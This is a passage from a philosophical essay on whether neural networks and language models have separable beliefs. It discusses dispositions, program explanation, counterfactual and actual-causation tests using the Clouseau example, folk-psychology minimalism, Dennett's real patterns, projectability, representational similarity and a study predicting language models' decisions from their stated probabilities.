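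L is about 2.45 × 10⁻⁸ watt-ohms per square kelvin. At 300 kelvin, a metal with roughly copper's electrical conductivity, 6 × 10⁷ siemens per metre, should therefore have a thermal conductivity of about 440 watts per metre per kelvin. Copper's measured value is about 400.

A copper wire's thermal and electrical conductivity are still different dispositions. A temperature difference triggers the first and heat flows, while a voltage triggers the second and a current flows. Diamond conducts heat extremely well but is normally an electrical insulator. Yet if the wire's two conductivities are both identical to the same base, they are identical to each other.

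In his version of the identity view, Stephen Mumford claims only that each instance of a disposition is identical to an instance of its base. This lets glasses and eggshells be fragile for different reasons, but it doesn't help with the wire, whose two conductivities would still be one instance. Armstrong could accept that the wire has one property with two names, since he thought the names of dispositions were just convenient ways of talking about underlying properties.

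Suppose now that two of Clouseau's beliefs have exactly the same base. The three views give different results:

| View | Can a dispositional belief be a cause? | Could the two beliefs be separate causes? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prior, Pargetter and Jackson | No, only its base can | No, because neither is a cause |
| Armstrong | Yes, because it is its base | No, because they are one cause with two names |
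| McKitrick | Yes, as well as its base | Possibly, because they are distinct and each can be a cause |

But two beliefs stored in the same weights can have different bases, because a base is a property, and a set of weights has many properties. In the linear memory with cues at right angles, a Clouseau who is sure of both opinions has the weights w = (1, 1, 0, 0). His answer about the hotel depends only on w · k₁ being 1, and his answer about the train only on w · k₂ being 1. Both are facts about the same four weights, but either could be true without the other. Similarly, in the metal, the charge on each electron matters to the flow of current, and the energy it carries matters to the flow of heat.

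Armstrong could therefore identify the two opinions with different properties of the weights, which would make them separate causes. The equation "w · k₁ = 1" describes the weights whether or not anyone asks about the hotel, just as a description of a glass's structure is true whether or not anyone strikes it. This is a reply to the objection that the equation merely restates the disposition, since the memory gets its answer by calculating w · k₁. On Armstrong's view, whether beliefs can be separate causes depends partly on how finely one distinguishes their bases.

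### Explaining an effect without causing it

Jackson still accepted explanations that cite dispositions. He and Philip Pettit argued that a property can explain an effect without causing it, by ensuring that something else that causes it is present. They called this program explanation, because a computer program similarly ensures that suitable electrical events occur in the machine, though only those events produce the result.

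One of their examples is a closed flask that cracks when the water in it boils. A particular molecule struck the glass at a weak point and broke a bond. The boiling made it practically certain that some molecule would hit the glass hard enough, though the boiling itself didn't strike anything. "The flask cracked because the water was boiling" is therefore a good explanation, and it tells us that the flask would have cracked even if that molecule had missed, which the story of the one molecule leaves out.

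Similarly, to say that Network A believes that dogs have fur is to say that its weights are somewhere in the region B_p. This ensures that the network has some setting or other that will produce the right verdict. People usually explain one another's behavior this way too. Someone who says that John believed there was beer in the refrigerator doesn't know anything about his neurons.

One objection is that dispositions may be the wrong kind of property for this account. Bliss and Fernandez (2010), in *Program explanation and higher-order properties*, argue that the account works for higher-level properties but not for higher-order ones. Philosophers usually say that a higher-level property belongs to a whole made of smaller parts, as temperature belongs to water, while a higher-order property is the property of having some other property that meets a condition. Jackson and Prior regard dispositions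 as higher-order properties, so the objection applies directly to their view. It may be less serious for some beliefs in networks, because the equation w · k₁ = 1 summarizes the values of four weights, much as a temperature summarizes the motions of many molecules.

Program explanation alone does not distinguish Clouseau's two routes to the conclusion that the butler is lying. Suppose that on Monday he reasons from his belief about the hotel, and on Thursday from his belief about the train. He has both beliefs on both days, and either would have been enough for the conclusion. Each belief ensures that he has some basis for the conclusion, so citing either one explains it equally well on both days.

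The account works better if we apply it to each step of the routes separately. On Monday, Clouseau walks past the shuttered hotel and the thought that it is closed comes to mind. His stored belief about the hotel, together with this reminder, ensures that he has the thought, and the thought then causes his conclusion. His belief about the train does not help ensure that he thinks of the hotel. But this approach works only if a thought, or at least an activation pattern, comes between the stored belief and the conclusion.

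### Clark's test and the belief in reserve

Andy Clark proposed a more direct way to identify individual beliefs as causes. In *Dealing in Futures*, he treats talk about beliefs as a comment on a person's overall skills and knowledge, so he does not expect each belief to have its own place in the brain. But in his 1991 paper *Radical Ascent*, he accepts that it must be possible to say which beliefs caused an action.

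His method begins by establishing that a being is a believer at all, which requires, among other things, that it grasp the relevant concepts and have a conscious mental life. Network A would presumably fail at this point. If the being is a believer, a belief counts as a cause of its action when the following is true:

if the agent hadn't had the belief, she wouldn't have performed the action

The test has the advantage of not requiring anyone to find the belief among the weights. It also gives the right result in simple cases. If Clouseau's belief about the train was his only reason to suspect the butler, he would not have suspected him without it.

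Stich replied with a case in which Clouseau has both beliefs, but the one about the train is more salient and he reasons only from it. If he had lacked it, he might well have recalled from long-term memory that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. By Clark's test, the belief about the train was then not a cause, even though he used it. Stich points out that such cases are ordinary, because people often have several beliefs that could lead them to the same conclusion.

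The test cannot show which belief or beliefs Clouseau relied on. If either belief would have been enough without the other, removing just one never changes his conclusion. Neither belief therefore qualifies as a cause under the test, whether he relied on his belief about the hotel, the one about the train, or both.

Clark could reply that without the belief about the train, Clouseau would not have made exactly the same inference at exactly the same moment, since searching one's memory takes time. But the test would then count far too many things as causes, including a sneeze that delayed Clouseau's conclusion by a second.

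Block's example of a metal rod shows that the test can also count something as a cause when it isn't one. The rod heats up and sets off a bomb. It is made of a material whose electrical conductivity increases whenever its thermal conductivity does. If its electrical conductivity hadn't increased, the bomb wouldn't have exploded, so the increase in electrical conductivity passes the test. But the increase in thermal conductivity caused the explosion, because the bomb was set off by heat travelling along the rod.

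Two beliefs could be related in the same way. If a network could not lose its belief about the train without also losing its belief about the hotel, both beliefs would pass Clark's test even if the network had reasoned only from the one about the hotel. So the test can give the wrong result when either belief could replace the other, and also when one cannot be lost without the other.

### Holding the actual route fixed

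Later theories of actual causation, which concern what caused a particular outcome, deal with backup causes more successfully. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock developed influential versions in the early 2000s. They describe a situation with variables, and with equations for how each variable depends on others. For Stich's case, each variable can be 1 (present) or 0 (absent):

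train thought = train belief

hotel thought = hotel belief × (1 − train thought)

conclusion = 1 if either thought is 1, and otherwise 0

Because Clouseau has both the train belief and the hotel belief, he thinks of the train and not the hotel, and concludes that the butler is lying. Removing the train belief would make him think of the hotel instead, and he would still reach the same conclusion, so Clark's test fails.

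Hitchcock's remedy is to look at one route at a time and hold everything off that route at its actual value. The route from the train belief to the conclusion goes through the train thought. The hotel thought is off this route, so it is held at its actual value of 0. Setting the train belief to 0 then removes the conclusion, so the train belief was a cause. The only route from the hotel belief to the conclusion goes through the hotel thought, which never occurred. Removing the hotel belief makes no difference on that route, so the hotel belief was not a cause.

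These theories differ when both thoughts occurred and each was enough on its own. Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition counts each belief as a cause, while Halpern's 2015 revision counts the two together as a single cause. Either seems an acceptable way to say that Clouseau relied on both.

This approach works even for the four-unit Hopfield network, in which every weight helps to store both beliefs. The network signals that the butler is lying when units 3 and 4 match. If Clouseau has just walked past the hotel:

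| Change to the network | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Is the butler lying? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Delete the hotel belief | −1 | −1 | yes |
| Delete the hotel belief and hold unit 3 at 1 | 1 | −1 | no signal |
| Delete the train belief and hold unit 3 at 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |

Holding unit 3 at its actual value keeps the train pattern from taking over, and the conclusion then depends on the hotel belief but not the train belief. This is the right result, and it does not require the beliefs to have separate weights.

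But it did require a separate variable for each belief. A variable for the train belief makes sense only if some possible change would remove that belief and leave the hotel belief in place. The philosopher James Woodward calls this independent fixability. The Hopfield network meets this requirement because one can subtract what either pattern added to the weights. Ramsey and colleagues doubt that trained networks generally meet it, and they could fairly object that starting with two variables assumes what the argument was supposed to establish.

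Whether the variables exist depends on the network and the beliefs in question, so a definition of causation can't settle that dispute. Network A has no separate variable for the hidden pattern of "Cats have legs", because the patterns for three other statements determine it. In a language model, editing one fact often changes others about the same subject, so two facts about the hotel may not have separate variables even if a fact about the hotel and a fact about the train do.

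Block's bomb suggests that a disposition can explain an effect even if it can't be varied separately from another disposition. Nobody can change the rod's electrical conductivity without changing its thermal conductivity, but the current and the flow of heat are separate variables. The explosion depended on the flow of heat, which is the manifestation of thermal conductivity, so it is correct to cite thermal conductivity even though the same electrons are responsible for both dispositions.

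Clouseau's stored beliefs could be just as inseparable and still have separate manifestations. If his thoughts of the hotel and of the train are different activation patterns, researchers can suppress one, leave the other unchanged, and see whether he still reaches his conclusion. They can then cite the stored belief that manifested in the pattern he used. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson could agree if citing the belief means using it to explain his conclusion, not naming it as a cause.

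## Whether belief requires separate inner states

Ramsey, Stich and Garon would say that a network with all the dispositions of a believer still has no beliefs if nobody can separate one of its stored facts from another, whatever coordinates they choose and whichever activations they record. This follows only if beliefs must be separate at some level below everyday description, which several philosophers deny.

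### Folk psychology without a theory of the brain

Egan concedes much of the 1990 argument. She agrees that folk psychology is a theory that treats beliefs as inner causes of behavior, and as discrete in roughly the way Ramsey and colleagues describe. But she thinks these claims describe beliefs only in folk psychology's own terms. A typical generalization is that someone who wants something and believes that a certain action is the only way to get it will perform that action, other things being equal. This leaves open what beliefs are made of. Egan calls her reading of folk psychology minimalism.

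Egan's evidence comes partly from research on children. By the age of six or seven, they are good at explaining people's behavior by their beliefs and desires, and nothing suggests that they have any opinion about how these inner causes are built. Adults largely agree about who believes what, though most have no idea what beliefs are. Egan writes that it would not matter for predicting other people's behavior if beliefs turned out to be "some sort of mysterious soulstuff".

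Bogdan makes a similar argument in *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*. Folk psychology might require only that something or other implements beliefs, as paper transactions implement exchanges of money, in which case discoveries about networks are very unlikely to refute it. Or it might require the brain itself to work with separate, sentence-like units. Connectionism could refute that version, but Bogdan finds no good evidence that ordinary people are committed to it. He adds that introspection doesn't supply any, because his own spontaneous thinking seems to him a stream of loose associations, which would favor connectionism if it favored anything.

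However, what people think about beliefs can't by itself settle whether beliefs require separate inner states. A child can pick out gold rings without having heard of atoms, but a ring made of the wrong atoms still isn't gold. Beliefs might likewise need a certain inner structure that nobody has in mind when talking about them. Egan and Bogdan do show that Ramsey and colleagues can't infer a need for separate parts directly from the way people talk about Henry's keys or Clouseau's inference. Ramsey and colleagues need a further argument that only separate parts could make such talk true.

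Minimalism also has a limit. If Clouseau reasoned from the hotel on Monday and from the train on Thursday, something in him must have differed between the two days, though it could have been a passing activation pattern rather than a separate piece of storage. If nothing in him differed, it would be hard to see how one description could be true of Monday and the other of Thursday, even on Egan's reading.

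### The sickle-cell gene

Egan uses the gene for sickle-cell anaemia as an example of something that is discrete in one theory but has no discrete counterpart in a lower-level one. In molecular genetics, the gene plays a distinct role in the body's development. Egan wrote in 1995 that nobody had yet described it biochemically, and that the complex structure realising it would probably have no special significance for biochemistry. Nobody would conclude from this that the gene doesn't cause the disease.

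Sickle-cell disease was a poor choice of example. In the 1950s, Vernon Ingram found that the haemoglobin of people with the disease differs from the usual kind by a single amino acid, and biologists later traced the difference to one letter of DNA. Chemists can identify that letter, and researchers can change it while leaving almost all the rest of the DNA as it was. If the brain stored beliefs like this, Ramsey and colleagues would have no objection.

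The analogy between genes and beliefs partly holds. Chemistry has no special law for the sickle-cell gene, because the same reactions copy and read every gene. So a cause in one science doesn't need its own law in a more basic science, and beliefs could be causes even if a theory of networks never mentions them. But a gene has a discrete realiser, a particular stretch of DNA, so it doesn't show that something discrete can exist without one.

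A musical chord is a better example. When two notes sound together, every molecule of air between the instrument and the listener takes part in both. Yet a tuning fork responds only to the note that matches its pitch, and the musician can stop one note while the other continues. Things can therefore act and change separately while sharing all their parts. However, physicists can describe the notes separately, as two frequencies, much as the right coordinates separate Clouseau's two opinions in the linear memory. The chord supports the claim that beliefs don't need separate parts, but not the stronger claim that beliefs could be discrete even if no description of the network separated them. It is hard to think of an example that would support the stronger claim.

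Egan's stronger point is that theories of stored sentences also have to treat some beliefs as dispositions. If every belief needed its own separate inner state, most people would not believe that there are fewer than 47 planets, whether their brains worked as networks or by storing sentences.

### One state for each concept

Martin Davies made a related demand about concepts. Someone who hears that Oscar is a bachelor can infer that he is unmarried, and can make the same inference about Elmer. Davies thought common sense requires a single inner state, corresponding to the concept of a bachelor, that produces both inferences. Distributed networks seem not to have such states. Smolensky had observed that the part of an activation pattern that stands for coffee depends on whether the coffee is in a cup, in a jar or with sugar, and that these variants have only a family resemblance. Davies thought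 only behaviorism could avoid the conclusion that a mind built like this has no thoughts.

Egan replies that this is a false dilemma. Common sense may well assume that one ability lies behind both inferences, but an ability doesn't need a single mechanism. She suspects that Davies's demand comes from the theory that minds work like conventional computers, and that philosophers had known this theory for so long that they mistook parts of it for common sense. Language models may also come closer to meeting the demand than Smolensky's example suggests, since researchers can identify and replace features such as the one for Texas.

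### Belief as a pattern in what someone does

Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, goes further than Egan and holds that anyone with the right dispositions is a believer, whatever is inside her head. He compares belief to a personality trait. Something in extraverts' brains makes them sociable, but it would be silly to insist that they must have an internal switch set to "E". Even if scientists found such a switch, it would not be what "extravert" had meant all along. Believers might likewise turn out to have a stored representation for each belief, but Schwitzgebel sees no good evidence that they always do.

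One of his examples is forgetting. At college he could easily recall that his roommate's best friend had the surname Guericke. Later he could only recognise the name among alternatives, then did so less and less reliably, and finally forgot it. He sees no exact moment at which the belief disappeared. A network whose output for "Dogs have fur" drifts from 0.95 towards 0.5 as it learns other things would be similar.

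Dennett's 1991 paper *Real Patterns* explains how such a pattern can be more than a convenient fiction. Suppose a picture consists of 900 black and white dots. Listing the color of each takes 900 binary digits. If the picture shows regular black bars with nine stray dots, describing the bars and then listing the strays takes fewer digits. Ten digits can identify any one of the 900 dots, so the list of strays takes 90. For Dennett, the bars are real because recognising them makes this shorter description possible, even though a description of the bars alone would be wrong about nine dots.

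For Dennett, beliefs are patterns of this kind in behavior. Someone who knows that John wants a beer and that he thinks there is one in the refrigerator can predict his trip to the kitchen from those two facts, whereas predicting it from his neurons would take a vast number. The prediction from his beliefs and desires will sometimes be wrong, but it takes very little effort, and it works whether or not his neurons store his beliefs separately. Dennett also accepted that two observers might see different patterns in the same behavior, each with its own exceptions, and that there might be no further fact about which of them was right. If so, there may be no fact about which belief Clouseau relied on unless the difference shows in something he does or is disposed to do.

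The best argument for these views is that people have successfully ascribed beliefs for thousands of years while knowing almost nothing about the brain. If neuroscientists found that the brain stores all its memories in superposition, people would still say that John thinks there is beer in the refrigerator, and they would predict his behavior just as well as before.

Egan objects that the right behavior isn't enough for belief. She imagines a robot that behaves exactly like a human because Martian scientists operate it by remote control. Everyone could predict its behavior by ascribing beliefs to it, but the beliefs that produce that behavior are the Martians'. She therefore adds an autonomy condition, that no outsider directly controls the subject's speech and movements. She also thinks it is a mistake to deny that beliefs are causes. The "because" in "She quit smoking because she believed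 it was affecting her health" seems to have the same meaning as the "because" in a sentence that attributes a fire to an electrical fault.

Schwitzgebel can handle the robot more easily than Dennett can, because the dispositions in his account of belief include having experiences and making inferences, which the robot presumably doesn't do. Dennett could reply that anyone who followed the radio signals would find a better pattern, one that included the Martians. Either way, the example doesn't count against attributing beliefs to ordinary networks, because their answers come from their own weights and activations.

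### What representationalists want to add

Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, in *Against dispositionalism*, accept that believers have characteristic dispositions but ask what produces them. A fragile glass doesn't break until something hits it, and in their view a disposition to act similarly needs a mental event, such as the activation of a representation, to trigger it. If dispositionalists answer that the base of the disposition causes the action, they have to say what the base is. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that if it is neural, it would vary so much between people with the same belief that no useful law could cover it. If it is psychological, it must be a mental representation, and the dispositionalist has adopted their theory.

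This leaves out a kind of base that the linear memory has. Clouseau's opinion about the hotel is a relation between his weights and a cue, w · k₁ = 1. This relation is not a particular piece of the memory, and it doesn't look much like a sentence. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could still call it a representation, but then a memory that superposes everything can contain representations, and their view would no longer support Ramsey and colleagues.

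Their most concrete evidence comes from a card-sorting task of the 1950s. People making a pile of spades and clubs work faster and make fewer mistakes than people making a pile of cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, even though the two piles contain the same cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain that the second group represents the task with negations, which take longer to process. A dispositionalist can report that one belief about the task comes with quick sorting and the other with slow sorting, but can't easily say why.

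This is good evidence that the form of a representation affects behavior. But it concerns a representation that people are actively using. A network could produce different activation patterns for the two instructions no matter how it stores its lasting knowledge. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum themselves write that representationalism allows for "the most simple and the most byzantine memory architectures". So even a complete refutation of dispositionalism wouldn't show that stored beliefs must be separate.

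They also think the question about planets has an empirical answer. Other things being equal, people should confirm a stored belief faster than one they have to infer, so someone who has stored only that there are eight planets should take longer to agree that there are fewer than 127 than to agree that there are eight. Network A shows one limit of this test, since it judges every statement in a single pass, whether or not the statement was in its training data.

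Representationalists often attribute two conflicting beliefs to someone whom Schwitzgebel would describe as in between believing and not believing. David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran north–south, that a nearby railway ran east–west, and that the two were parallel. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum suggest that such beliefs can coexist because they are stored separately in the mind and used on different occasions. Mandelbaum even holds that someone who hears that dogs are made of paper believes it, although she rejects it at once and also believes the opposite. Schwitzgebel thinks it is unhelpful to say that a person holds two contradictory beliefs. Making sense of the claim requires explaining when she acts on each belief, and that explanation already describes her dispositions.

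The two approaches would also differ about the language model that used a false law of gravity in some tasks and rejected it in others. On the representationalist account, the model might store two conflicting representations and use them for different tasks. This claim is riskier than Schwitzgebel's because researchers could look for the two representations and fail to find them.

Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that there are several kinds of in-between belief. Someone who can pick out an old friend's name from a list but can't recall it has stored the name but has trouble retrieving it. Antonio, who feels sure of a higher power in church and doubts it in debates, has conflicting beliefs. Ben, who reads that a bridge is closed and drives to it the next morning anyway, either acts on an old belief or follows a habit while his new belief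 stays inactive. A dispositionalist can truly say that all three people partly match a stereotype, but this description misses differences that matter for helping someone like Ben.

Moore and Botterill's main objection to dispositionalism is that what a belief leads someone to do depends on everything else in her mind. Most people who think a cup contains hemlock won't drink from it, but Socrates did. Someone who believes it is 6.30 a.m. may leap out of bed or go back to sleep. Believing that Napoleon died on St Helena doesn't typically lead someone to do anything, except perhaps answer a quiz question correctly. Moore and Botterill compare dispositionalism to defining the distance between two places by how long the journey takes by each means of transport.

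Schwitzgebel can reply that the dispositions include inferences, so that someone with the belief about Napoleon would conclude that he died on an island. But the list of such inferences is endless, and the information that Napoleon died on St Helena unites them. It is hard to see how anything could have all these dispositions without holding that information in some reusable form. This gives us a reason to expect a suitable inner state in every believer, but it doesn't show that belief is such a state by definition or that the state has to be separate from others. Moore and Botterill also insist that beliefs come in many formats, including map-like ones and memories of how rosemary smells, so they could perhaps accept a distributed format too.

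The views give these verdicts on the network that has the right dispositions but no separable parts:

| View | Does the network have beliefs? |
| --- | --- |
| Ramsey and colleagues | No |
| Egan | Yes, if its own inner states cause its behavior in the way folk psychology describes |
| Schwitzgebel | Yes, to the extent that it matches the stereotype, including any experiences that belong to it |
| Dennett | Yes, if ascribing beliefs to it predicts its behavior well |
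| Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum | Only if representations with the right content explain its behavior |
| Moore and Botterill | Only if it holds the information in a form that can combine with its other information and goals |

### Whether believers have anything in common

Ramsey and colleagues have a second argument, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor suggested. Networks A and B both store the information that dogs have fur, and so would a network trained on a few more or a few fewer statements. But Ramsey and colleagues saw no other feature shared by all these networks that connectionist theory could describe. They called the collection "a chaotically disjunctive set".

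This matters because in folk psychology we generalize from some people who hold a belief to others who hold it. Philosophers call a predicate projectable if finding a feature in some of the things it applies to is a reason to expect the feature in the rest. "Is made of copper" is projectable because we can learn about other pieces of copper by testing one. We can't learn about the research assistant in Alice's office by examining the stapler there, so "is in Alice's office" is not projectable. If connectionism implies that "believes that dogs have fur" is not projectable either, then that predicate does not name a natural kind, and psychologists have no use for it.

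Smolensky replied in 1995, in a paper with the subtitle *A Case for Belief*, that connectionist theory does have suitable predicates. They describe the geometry of a network's weights rather than the values of particular ones. The idea is easiest to follow in a network without hidden units, whose output exceeds 0.9, and so counts as "true", when:

w · x_p + b > 2.2

All the settings of the weights and bias that meet this condition lie on one side of a flat boundary. If two such networks believe p, a third network whose weights and bias are the averages of theirs also believes p, because the average of two numbers above 2.2 is also above 2.2. The networks that believe p therefore form an orderly set, and at least one general fact is true of them.

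With hidden units, the settings that produce the right answers may no longer form a convex region, so averaging two correct settings can give an incorrect one. The small hand-built network that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1 has hidden biases of 0 and −1 and output weights of 1 and −2. Swapping the hidden units, along with their connections, changes none of its answers. But averaging the original and swapped networks gives two hidden biases of −0.5 and two output weights of −0.5, and this network outputs 0 for every input.

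Stich and Ted Warfield, replying to Smolensky in the same volume, were not persuaded by his defense of belief. One reason for doubt is that the condition above mostly restates the network's output for p, whereas members of a natural kind should have further features in common. Another is that a network's weights meet the conditions for many beliefs at once, so we can't tell from the geometry alone which belief was active on a given occasion. Still, the natural-kind argument works only if there is no common feature at all, which is hard to prove. Ramsey had moved away from that argument by 1994.

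### Comparing activation spaces

Swapping hidden units changes the order of the numbers in each activation pattern but not the distances between patterns. In 2000, Aarre Laakso and Gary Cottrell, who had earlier suggested that beliefs might be activation patterns, proposed using these distances to compare two networks. They would measure the distance between the hidden patterns for every pair of inputs in each network, then calculate the correlation between the two lists of distances.

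If three statements produce the activation patterns (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4) in a network with two hidden units, the distances between the patterns are 3, 4 and 5. If the corresponding distances in a network with three hidden units are 6, 8 and 10, the two sets of distances correlate perfectly, even though the networks differ in size and may not share a single weight. Laakso and Cottrell trained networks on the same classification task with different input codes and numbers of hidden units, and found that the networks developed similar hidden representations.

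Later work found some similarity even between models that had learned from different kinds of data. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues reported that more capable language models match image models more closely in which items they represent as similar. But the match was still low, about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is a complete match.

These results count against the claim that networks with the same knowledge have nothing describable in common. But they show shared concepts more clearly than shared beliefs. The distance between "Fish have fleas" and each other statement could be the same in two networks, even if one classifies it as true and the other as false. To find a common feature of believers, researchers would have to compare both where each network places the statements and where it draws the boundary between "true" and "false".

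### Predicting a model's choices from its beliefs

If "believes that p" is a useful predicate for language models, knowing what a model believes should help someone predict what it will do. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this on nine models. They used three tasks, with 500 cases each:

- deciding whether patients described in a US health survey have chronic kidney disease;
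- working out whether a certain player in a game called Werewolf is secretly a werewolf;
- predicting which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result.

Each model answered sixteen separate questions about every case. Three were about how likely something was, for example that the patient had kidney disease. Thirteen required a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Twelve of these came in three equivalent forms. A model might have to screen anyone whose probability of disease was at least 20%, or treat a missed case as four times as bad as an unnecessary test, or choose whether to accept a bet that wins four points if the patient is ill and loses one if not. Someone who maximises expected payoff would make the same choice in all three forms.

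Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, represents the model's degree of belief about each case. For a yes-or-no question, their formula is:

log-odds of "yes" = a + b × ln(z / (1 − z)), with b above 0

The numbers a and b are fixed for each question, and only z varies from case to case. If a is 2.8 and b is 2 for the screening question, the model recommends screening half the time when z is about 0.2, 88% of the time when z is 0.4, and 4% of the time when z is 0.05.

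They estimated a and b from some of the cases and made predictions about others. In those other cases, they worked out z from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict all thirteen decisions, then did the reverse. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time (guessing would achieve 50%) and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one made almost no difference.

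When Smolin and Wilder fitted a version of the formula to two of the tasks and applied it to the third, it still explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variation in the best models' decisions. For these models, asking for a probability alone predicted more than 90% as well as using all the other answers. Weaker models were less consistent and often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision.

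This is close to what Dennett would look for, because one number summarises sixteen answers, with some errors, as the bars summarise the 900 dots. The models' choices also fit what they say, which is good evidence for a dispositionalist but covers only part of the stereotype. A simple formula that calculated a patient's risk and compared it with a threshold would do just as well on the kidney task, and nobody would say it believes anything. The models have a better claim to belief because the same model can also judge players in a game and the results of experiments.

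Egan considers success in prediction strong evidence of belief, though further discoveries about what causes the behavior could overturn it. Representationalists could take the results to suggest that the models represent internally how likely something is, but the experiment didn't examine their internal workings. Smolin and Wilder explicitly leave open whether belief requires a particular kind of internal state.

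The results hardly bear on the objection of Ramsey and colleagues. All sixteen questions about a case concern the same proposition, so they can't show whether a model can use one belief while another stays idle. The beliefs are also mostly new, since the model has presumably never encountered the patient's case and forms its opinion from the description in the prompt, as the train passenger forms his when he opens his eyes.

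In a further experiment on such opinions, two of the models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, wrote five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per task and gave a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. The weights dispose a model towards certain opinions, but the belief that predicts its next choice is held partly in the conversation, like the information that Anna lives in Lisbon.

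### Whether a false theory would show that there are no beliefs

In 1990, Stich thought that if folk psychology requires separate inner states and people turn out not to have them, then there are no beliefs. A year later he had changed his mind. Even if common sense makes many false claims about beliefs, it does not follow that beliefs don't exist, and he could find no good argument connecting the two claims.

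The missing step is a theory of reference, which explains how words pick out things. According to one such theory, a word refers to whatever fits most of the descriptions people associate with it. If nothing fits most of what people say about beliefs, "belief" refers to nothing. But a strict version would also imply that almost nothing else exists, since every scientific theory probably contains some mistakes. Stich calls this result "pan-eliminativism".

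According to a rival theory, a word refers to whatever its history leads back to, which is the thing people first used it for. Suppose the story of Jonah grew out of the less dramatic life of a real man, and someone else, now forgotten, survived for three days inside a great fish. Most people think "Jonah" refers to the first man, although the description fits the second better. On this theory, "belief" could easily refer to an inner state very unlike what people imagine. But the theory seems to let words refer too easily, since "phlogiston" might then refer to oxygen.

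In 1990, Ramsey, Stich and Garon assumed that the truth lay somewhere in between. Stich later came to think that when a theory is badly mistaken, there is no truth about whether its terms refer to anything. Philosophers test theories of reference against people's intuitions, and he suggests an exercise to show that people don't always have them. The exercise is to imagine giving up the claims of a theory you accept, one after another, and to ask at each step whether its main term still refers to anything. In his experience, most people eventually have no clear opinion, though he admits that he lacks the data to prove this. If he is right, and folk psychology is as mistaken as eliminativists think, then "there are no beliefs" is neither true nor false.

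Stich and Ravenscroft (1994) point out a further problem in *What is folk psychology?*: the term "folk psychology" is ambiguous. It can mean the theory implicit in everyday talk about the mind, or a body of information in people's heads that enables them to predict one another. If people have no such information and predict one another in some other way, for instance by imagining themselves in another person's position, then folk psychology in the second sense doesn't exist, and the eliminativist can't argue that it is false.

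Stich also doubts that the answer would matter if there were one. Ordinary reference is only one of many ways to connect words with things. On some of the others, "believes that p" would apply to plenty of people, and he thinks the ordinary way is special only because our intuitions favor it. He still thinks it important to find out how minds work and how much of folk psychology is wrong, but he calls asking whether its terms refer "at best a quixotic enterprise". This is easier to accept for phlogiston than for belief, because whether someone lied depends on what they believed, so if nobody believes anything, the butler didn't lie to Clouseau.
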